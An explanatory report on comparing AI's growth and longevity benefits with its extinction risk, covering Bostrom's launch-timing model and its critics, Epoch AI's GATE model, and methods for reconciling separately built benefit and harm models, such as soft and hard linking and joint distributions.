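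### Bostrom's comparison of lifespans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want AI far more capable than humans, if they care about their own lives and ignore people not yet born. The average person now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once with a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

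(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any x below about 97 per cent. This is Jones's cutoff, with years of life in place of welfare. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a steady fraction each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If p₀ is the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the present death rate (1/40) and m₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), the best time to launch is

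t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years, after which the risk is 32 per cent. If research cuts the risk by 20 per cent a year, the wait is seven years and the risk at launch is 10 per cent. If research cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch at once, because waiting costs more lives than it saves.

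Bostrom's fuller models change the length of the wait. Discounting later years at 3 per cent extends it from nine years to fifteen in the first example. A higher quality of life after launch shortens it, and reluctance to gamble with one's remaining years lengthens it. The most important addition divides safety research into phases. Researchers learn fastest when they can test the finished system, so the best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version with safety tests, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing gives better results than any date fixed in advance.

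Medical progress without superintelligence would reduce people's risk of dying while they wait for it. Bostrom gives the example of treatments expected to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of death than they now face in ten years. Similarly, under the formula, a 90 per cent fall in the death rate would raise the best wait in the first example from nine years to 53. The effect is much smaller in the model with phases, where most safety gains come early and a 3 per cent discount rate gives the distant future little weight. Even if mortality fell to the level expected after superintelligence, the pause in that model would lengthen only modestly. With a 1.5 per cent rate, the pause can become long if the risk from AI is still high.

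### Objections to Bostrom

The most common objection concerns future people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade many people to care about distant generations, now counts only the living. He also thinks Bostrom can avoid responsibility for the conclusions by presenting them as mere calculations from one point of view. In reply to similar criticism from other readers, Bostrom has said that he would not endorse this point of view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a sound moral outlook. He notes that governments, too, mostly serve their present citizens.

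Even a little concern for future people changes the results a lot. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the first example, this assumption would lengthen the wait from nine years to about 22 and cut the risk at launch from 32 to 16 per cent.

Another objection concerns how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that x can be read as the expected share of people who die. The comparison then gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous, and if future generations count at all, the gamble is worse than the plan. Bostrom answers that the comparison is meant only to show when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He adds that killing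 people may be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed.

Readers also doubted that everyone would get the longer life. If only one person in ten did and the others still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77 per cent. Nine people in ten would then bear that risk without living any longer. Bostrom discusses how the best launch date differs between people, and argues that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. He leaves aside whether some countries or developers would keep most of the benefits.

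Critics also objected to the baseline. Bostrom tests the effect of medical breakthroughs but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so the main results compare superintelligence with a world in which medicine never lengthens life. An analyst could give such breakthroughs a probability and average the results. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but says progress has been slow and treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world.

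Häggström's remaining objections can't be met by changing a number in Bostrom's models. Many people care about things other than the length and quality of their lives, such as the survival of humanity, and would reject even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He would also want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Bostrom does warn that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military projects.

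### GATE and the missing harm side

Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Bostrom all take the effects of AI on growth or lifespan as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how the growth would come about. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase the computing power available to AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks and provides more "digital workers" to do them. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The model's limits on growth include the cost of expanding chip production quickly and the tasks that people still have to do. A planner chooses investment to maximise the present value of consumption.

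Epoch AI calls *GATE* an integrated assessment model, but it covers only the economy and AI technology. Users can have displaced workers leave the labour force, which reduces output, but the model includes no chance of catastrophe. It resembles a version of the climate model DICE with no damage from warming. Users can also impose a cap on large training runs, and the model then estimates the growth lost but not any harm the cap would prevent.

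Adding an outside figure, such as the survey estimate of 0.38 per cent, to the model's output would repeat the mismatch between growth and risk. A consistent pairing needs a yearly risk that depends on the same computing power or level of automation that produces the growth. The welfare to maximise is then

W = Σ S(t) × u(c(t)) / (1 + ρ)^t

where S(t) is the chance that humanity has survived to year t, c(t) is consumption, ρ is the discount rate and u is yearly welfare. It also needs a value for being alive. Without a risk of extinction, adding a constant to everyone's welfare has no effect on the planner's choices, so a growth model can leave it out. Once there is such a risk, the constant largely decides how much risk is acceptable, as the gap between 0.28 and 16 per cent shows.

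If more computing power brings more danger, a planner who knows this will invest more slowly or spend more on safety. Multiplying the original growth path by a survival probability therefore evaluates a plan the planner would no longer choose. Growiec and Prettner modeled a risk that rises with consumption and found that with γ at 1.5 the planner essentially never accepted AI, though the high value they place on life makes that result more extreme.

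The baselines also differ. *GATE* leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, so its run without AI has little long-run growth, whereas Jones assumes growth of about 2 per cent a year without AI. Measuring AI's benefit against the *GATE* run would credit AI with that ordinary growth. Epoch AI points out that the omission can also make AI's effect look too small, because the model leaves out what AI could do for research in other fields.

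### Which disagreements are about values

The highest acceptable risk ranges from 0.28 to 97 per cent, and changing one assumption at a time shows where the differences come from. The second and third rows of the table use Jones's formula with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates. The fourth adds a discount rate to Bostrom's comparison of 40 years with 1,400.

| Calculation | Highest acceptable risk |
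|---|---|
| **Growiec and Prettner's baseline** | 0.28% |
| **The same, with a year of life worth six years of consumption** | 16% |
| **The same, with AI also cutting the death rate by half a percentage point** | 30% |
| **Bostrom's comparison, with later years discounted at 3%** | 44% |
| **Bostrom's comparison, without discounting** | 97% |

The step from 0.28 to 16 per cent depends mostly on evidence, because economists can observe what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The step to 30 per cent depends on a forecast about medicine. Neither step requires anyone to change their moral views. Nor does settling whether a survey figure covers the same futures as a growth figure, or whether the world without AI includes ordinary growth and medical progress.

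The step from 44 to 97 per cent is a disagreement about values, since it depends on whether a year of life in the distant future matters as much as one now. The choice to count only the living is also a value judgement, which no data can settle. Jones identifies another, which is whether a one-in-ten chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of one person in ten. The two are equally bad for an individual who doesn't know who will die, and the formula treats them as equal. Many people think extinction is much worse, and for them every cutoff in the table is too high.

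The choice of γ, the measure of risk aversion, depends on both evidence and values. Economists estimate γ from how people save and insure themselves, but it isn't obvious that a preference for steady income should decide what risks humanity takes with its own survival. Growiec and Prettner also expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision about AI, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks.

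## How to combine or compare estimates built separately

Estimates from separate teams, such as a growth forecast for AI and a survey of extinction risk, can inform the same decision if someone aligns their assumptions or works out how much the differences matter. This can take anywhere from an afternoon of reading to years of joint modelling, and the quicker methods are often enough.

### A table of assumptions

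The easiest remedy is to list each model's assumptions side by side. For the hypothetical tool, which at adoption level a has a benefit of 10a billion dollars a year and a harm of 12a² billion, an analyst might compile this table from the two teams' reports.

| Assumption | Benefit model | Harm model |
|---|---|---|
| **Version of the technology** | Standard edition | Standard edition |
| **Use** | 80% of firms | 40% of firms |
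| **Baseline** | No such tool | No such tool |
| **Time horizon** | One year, after roll-out | One year, after roll-out |
| **Discount rate** | None needed for a single year | None needed for a single year |
| **Effects included** | Gains to firms that adopt | Users getting in one another's way |
| **Date of the study** | 2026 | 2024 |

Only the assumption about level of use needs correcting. Judging by the dates, it may differ because the harm team made its forecast before uptake sped up. The two models should cover different effects, so the analyst checks for any effect that appears in both columns, which would be counted twice, or in neither. Neither column includes firms that decide against the tool because it has become too crowded.

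Two entries can have the same wording but cover different things. Krook-Riekkola, Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in top-down and bottom-up soft-linking*, found this when they connected a model of Sweden's economy to a model of its energy system. Drug makers account for 25 to 30 per cent of the value of Swedish chemical production but use little energy, so the economic model treats them as a separate industry and the energy model groups them with other chemicals. If the analyst applied the growth of the whole chemical industry to the energy model, a boom in medicines would wrongly appear as a large rise in energy use.

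The table should also record whether each figure is an input or an output of its model. *Planning for climate neutrality in the Nordic power sector* (Fejzic, Usher and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models of the sector, and electricity demand is an input in some and an output in others. An analyst can reset an input directly, but can change an output only by changing whatever produces it.

### Rescaling to one level of use

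If the table shows that the two estimates assume different levels of adoption, the analyst can try to adjust one to match the other. The benefit team's $8 billion at 80 per cent adoption becomes $4 billion at 40 per cent, because every firm gains the same amount. Subtracting the harm team's $1.92 billion gives the correct net benefit at 40 per cent adoption, $2.08 billion.

Rescaling the harm in the same way understates it. Doubling it for twice the use gives $3.84 billion, half the true figure of $7.68 billion, so the net benefit at 80 per cent adoption appears to be $4.16 billion instead of $0.32 billion. Simple rescaling is therefore safe only for an effect that grows in proportion to use. If 80 per cent adoption is more likely than 40 per cent, a correct estimate for 40 per cent doesn't help much.

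A harm report that gives two points on the curve allows a better attempt. If harm grows with the power k of adoption, then

k = ln(H₂ / H₁) / ln(a₂ / a₁)

With harm of $1.92 billion at 40 per cent adoption and $3 billion at 50 per cent, k is 2, and extending the curve to 80 per cent gives the correct $7.68 billion. This extension works only if the curve keeps the same shape at higher adoption. A network that works well until it overloads would look harmless at both of the lower points. Rescaling also cannot correct for different users, such as the committed vapers and casual experimenters in the e-cigarette studies.

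### Break-even analysis

When an assumption is doubtful, an analyst can calculate how much it would have to change to reverse the sign of the result. The tool's net benefit, 10a − 12a², is positive when adoption, a, is above zero and below 10/12, or about 83 per cent. A government confident that adoption will stay between 40 and 80 per cent can therefore expect a gain without deciding which team's forecast is better.

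When two assumptions are uncertain, the break-even point becomes a curve. If the harm is ca² and c is uncertain, the tool breaks even at an adoption of 10/c, which is 100 per cent if c is 10, 67 per cent if c is 15 and 50 per cent if c is 20. Someone who accepts the 80 per cent forecast needs to be sure that c is below 12.5 to conclude that the tool does more good than harm, and the harm team's estimate of 12 is only slightly below that.

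The method gives no probabilities, so a break-even point of 83 per cent is reassuring only to someone who thinks higher adoption is unlikely. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the harm curve. An analyst who wrongly assumed that harm is proportional to use would draw a straight line through the harm team's $1.92 billion, giving a harm of 4.8a and a net benefit of 5.2a. Because that net benefit is positive at every level of adoption above zero, the analyst would find no risk of a loss.

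### Scenarios that both models share

A more demanding remedy is for both teams to run their models on the same set of futures and subtract harm from benefit within each one. This requires the teams' cooperation, or at least access to their models.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether developers could avoid long waits for grid connections by building data centres where energy is plentiful and sending the computing there through fibre-optic cables. The study combined four of the International Energy Agency's pathways for data-centre growth with nine climate-policy pathways, and estimated costs and connection delays for 2030 in each of the 36 resulting cases.

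Running every case showed which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Moving data centres cut construction costs by 46 per cent in the slowest-growth pathway and 44 per cent in the fastest. Climate policy also had little effect on which places lose and gain data centres, and most of the moved capacity left the United States and Europe. But the amount of capacity stuck waiting for a grid connection depended heavily on climate policy, because more wind and solar power puts more strain on the grid. This effect was much stronger in India, South Africa and Japan than in France and Norway.

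Crossing two lists also produces combinations that cannot happen. Three of the nine climate pathways assume the world began strict emissions cuts in 2020, which it did not, and they account for 12 of the 36 cases. Qu and colleagues report 5th to 95th percentile ranges across the climate pathways, which in effect gives each pathway equal weight. With only nine pathways, such a range runs almost from the lowest result to the highest, so one of these three pathways can set one end of it.

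Other combinations are possible but doubtful. The fastest-growth pathway assumes that flexible siting and more on-site generation ease local constraints, while the strictest climate pathways tighten the limits on the grid. Both could be true if the on-site power came from wind, solar and batteries, but not if it came mostly from gas. Each country's mix of power sources also comes from the climate pathways and stays the same however many data centres the fastest-growth pathway adds. This probably matters little globally in 2030 but more where data centres cluster.

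Analysts can avoid most of this trouble by checking, before they run anything, whether a single course of events could lead to both halves of each pair. They can then drop the pairs that fail this check and explain the doubtful ones.

### Passing results back and forth

Linking the models can capture a harm that discourages use, which shared scenarios cannot do because they fix the level of use in advance. In soft linking, analysts keep the models separate and pass results between them until the results stop changing. In hard linking, the computer solves both models as one set of equations, as in the climate model DICE.

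Suppose that 80 per cent of firms would adopt the invented tool if it did no harm, and that each $1 billion of harm deters 5 per cent of all firms. At 80 per cent adoption, the harm model gives $7.68 billion of harm, which cuts adoption to 42 per cent. Harm then falls to $2.08 billion, and adoption recovers to 70 per cent. The next rounds give 51, 64 and 55 per cent, and adoption eventually settles at 59 per cent. The two models are then consistent, and the net benefit is $1.72 billion.

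Convergence isn't guaranteed. If each $1 billion of harm deters 10 per cent of firms, adoption jumps between about 80 and 3 per cent and never settles, even though 50 per cent would be a consistent answer. The usual fix is to move only part of the way to the new figure in each round. Averaging each new adoption figure with the previous one gives 42 per cent, then 50.4 per cent, then almost exactly 50.

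### A Swedish example

Krook-Riekkola and colleagues describe soft linking in more detail than most. Their economic model, EMEC, divides Swedish production into 26 sectors and measures it in money. Their energy model, TIMES-Sweden, works mostly in physical units and finds the cheapest technologies for meeting a given demand for steel, heat or transport.

In the Swedish case, the team first decided which model should determine each quantity where the two overlapped. Wene (1995) had argued in *Energy-Economy Analysis* that soft linking requires a common formal language for such overlaps. EMEC determined how much industry produced, and TIMES-Sweden determined how much energy this took, from which sources, and what electricity and heat cost. The team gave both models the same fuel import prices and energy taxes. They also wrote formulas, based on past data, to convert a sector's growth in money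 terms into tonnes of steel or paper. They ran EMEC first because it can run without an energy model.

By the second round, energy use for six energy-intensive products in 2035 had fallen by 14 per cent, mainly because TIMES-Sweden gave a higher electricity price than EMEC had assumed and demand for those products dropped. The results changed little in later rounds, and the team stopped after four, before the models had fully converged.

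| Emissions in 2035 (million tonnes of CO₂) | Models run separately | Models linked |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the new climate policy** | 56.5 | 51.9 |
| **With higher carbon prices** | 49.0 | 45.1 |
| **Reduction** | 7.5 | 6.8 |

Linking the models lowered the emissions forecast by 8 per cent but hardly changed the effect of the policy, which was a 13 per cent cut either way. The separate models would therefore have been almost as good for estimating the policy's effect alone. But an analyst who compared the linked run with the policy to the separate run without it would report a cut of 11.4 million tonnes, about two thirds too large.

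The work was slow because someone had to check each round by hand, for example for new fuels that EMEC doesn't contain. The team found that these checks also revealed errors and ways to improve both models. They set no numerical rule for stopping. *Decarbonisation of industry and the energy system* (2024), which links an industry model to an energy model, has explicit stopping rules, including that the average electricity price must change by less than €0.1 between rounds.

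### What a stopping rule can miss

Two models can agree on everything they exchange and still be inconsistent elsewhere. In *Linking energy system and macroeconomic growth models*, Bauer, Edenhofer and Kypreos (2007) joined the same two simple models first with a soft link and then with a hard link. In the soft link, the energy model's supply price and the growth model's purchase price for energy agreed to within about 0.5 per cent. Compared with the hard link, however, the soft link's energy prices were up to 15 per cent too low in early years and up to 15 per cent too high later.

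The cause was the interest rate. The energy model assumed a fixed 5 per cent, while the growth model's rate started high, because capital was scarce, and then fell. The soft link therefore made early investment in energy look too cheap, and long-run income was about 0.3 per cent lower than in the hard link. The mismatch in discount rates thus occurred again, even though the procedure was meant to remove mismatches. Passing the growth model's interest rate to the energy model did not solve the problem. Bauer and colleagues used arbitrary numbers and took the hard link as correct by definition, so the 15 per cent is an illustration, not a typical error.

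Helgesen and Tomasgard (2018) had a more encouraging result in *From linking to integration of energy system models*. They set up four versions of an automated exchange between an energy model and an economic model, and all four reached the same equilibrium in every test. They call this exchange "hard-linked", but Bauer and colleagues would call it soft, so readers need to check what a paper means by the term.

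Hard linking avoids the hidden contradiction but limits detail, because one large problem can become too hard to solve. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) describes the same choice for official US forecasts. The agency's current system passes results between modules, which can use different programming languages and are certain to be in equilibrium if they converge. A single mathematical structure should compute faster, but every module has to fit it. A compromise is to hard-link most of a model and soft-link the part that needs detail. *Bidirectional coupling of a long-term integrated assessment model REMIND v3.0.0* (2022) describes an example in which a long-term climate and economy model exchanges results with an hourly model of the power market.

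### A joint probability distribution

The most complete remedy is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of benefit and harm. The analyst can build one by using the same random draw of each uncertain input wherever that input appears, as the National Academies proposed for the social cost of carbon.

Suppose adoption of the invented tool is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, and the harm coefficient, c, is equally likely to be anywhere from 9 to 15, independent of adoption. If the analyst uses the same draw of adoption in both the benefit and harm models, the average net benefit is $1.52 billion and the chance of a loss is about 7 per cent. If the analyst draws adoption separately for each model, the average is the same, but the chance of a loss rises to about 24 per cent.

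The analyst has to decide which inputs the benefit and harm models share and how likely the values of those inputs are. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, found that uncertainty about population, productivity and climate sensitivity mattered more than structural differences between climate-economy models. That suggests concentrating on the shared inputs, though structure can also matter a lot, as it did in the three models behind the US government's estimates of the social cost of carbon. If nobody knows how benefit and harm are related, the analyst can only bound their joint distribution, using the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits.

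### The case for keeping models separate

All of these remedies except the table and break-even analysis push models towards common assumptions, which makes averaging them less effective at reducing error. Suppose four models of the same harm each have a typical error of 20 per cent. If the errors are independent, the average of the four has a typical error of 10 per cent. If half the variance of each error comes from an input they share, the typical error of the average is 16 per cent, and adding more models cannot bring it below 14 per cent. The models will also agree more closely, so the average will look more reliable than it is.

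In *Challenges in the harmonisation of global integrated assessment models*, Giarola, Mittal and colleagues (2021) gave six models the same population and economic growth, then the same technology costs, then the same climate policies. The range of forecasts for world carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 shrank from 37–47.3 billion tonnes to 36.8–39 billion. But the forecasts still differed on whether transport would use more electricity or less, so the narrow range for total emissions hid differences in how the world would reach that total. The team warned against using harmonisation as "a tool for flattening all the model differences".

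They also found that the standard global projections of population and economic growth already differed from what had happened between 2010 and 2020. They built a newer set, but any models that used the standard projections as common inputs would all have shared the error.

Harmonising can also help find mistakes. Schivley, Barone and colleagues (2024), in *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison*, gave four models of the American power system identical inputs. The team could usually trace initial differences in results to wrong input data, unintended settings or small differences in how the models treated investment and plant closures. After corrections, total costs for the main scenarios agreed to within 0.3 per cent, though the power plants in the models' solutions could still differ considerably. The choice of settings affected results more than the choice of model. For example,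 letting old plants close when they lost money, instead of at a fixed age, halved coal capacity almost at once under current policies.

This agreement shows that the four models solve the same problem correctly, but it doesn't show that the problem is the right one. All four minimise costs, and the team left growing demand from data centres out of the study, so none of them would capture its effect.

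Agreement between models is usually better evidence when their inputs differ. Fejzic and colleagues deliberately kept the original assumptions of their eight Nordic models and only converted the results to common units. Wind power made up more than half of generating capacity in 2050 across the models, despite their different assumptions about how much wind capacity each country could build. Results for carbon capture varied widely, so a government should be more cautious about relying on it. None of the models' results included new nuclear plants, but this agreement is weaker evidence because several models ruled them out in advance and at least four left out small reactors. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of a model's structure from those of its inputs.

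A benefit model and a harm model need common assumptions if their estimates are combined into a net estimate, but a second pair of models can use different ones. Several pairs, each internally consistent, represent the uncertainty better than one pair or a large group of models forced to share assumptions.

### When the assumptions are not published

If two reports don't state their assumptions, a reader can often recover some of them by division. For example, a total benefit of $8 billion a year and a gain of $100,000 per firm imply 80,000 users, while a total harm of $1.92 billion and a loss of $48,000 per firm imply 40,000. Each study's date and sources may show which version of the technology and which growth forecast it used, and the teams may answer a direct question.

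If division fails, the reader can still ask how large a mismatch would reverse the conclusion. Let B be the reported benefit and H the reported harm, and suppose that benefit is proportional to use and harm grows with its power k. At the benefit team's level of use, the gain disappears once that level exceeds the harm team's by a factor of

(B / H)^(1/k)

With a benefit of $8 billion and a harm of $1.92 billion, the net gain disappears if the benefit team assumed 4.2 times as much use as the harm team and harm is proportional to use. If harm grows with the square of use, 2.04 times as much is enough. The teams' assumptions differ by a factor of 2, which in the second case leaves a gain of $0.32 billion. Real forecasts often differ by a factor of 2. Unless the reported benefit is many times the reported harm, a reader who cannot learn what the teams assumed should quote the two figures separately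 rather than subtract one from the other.
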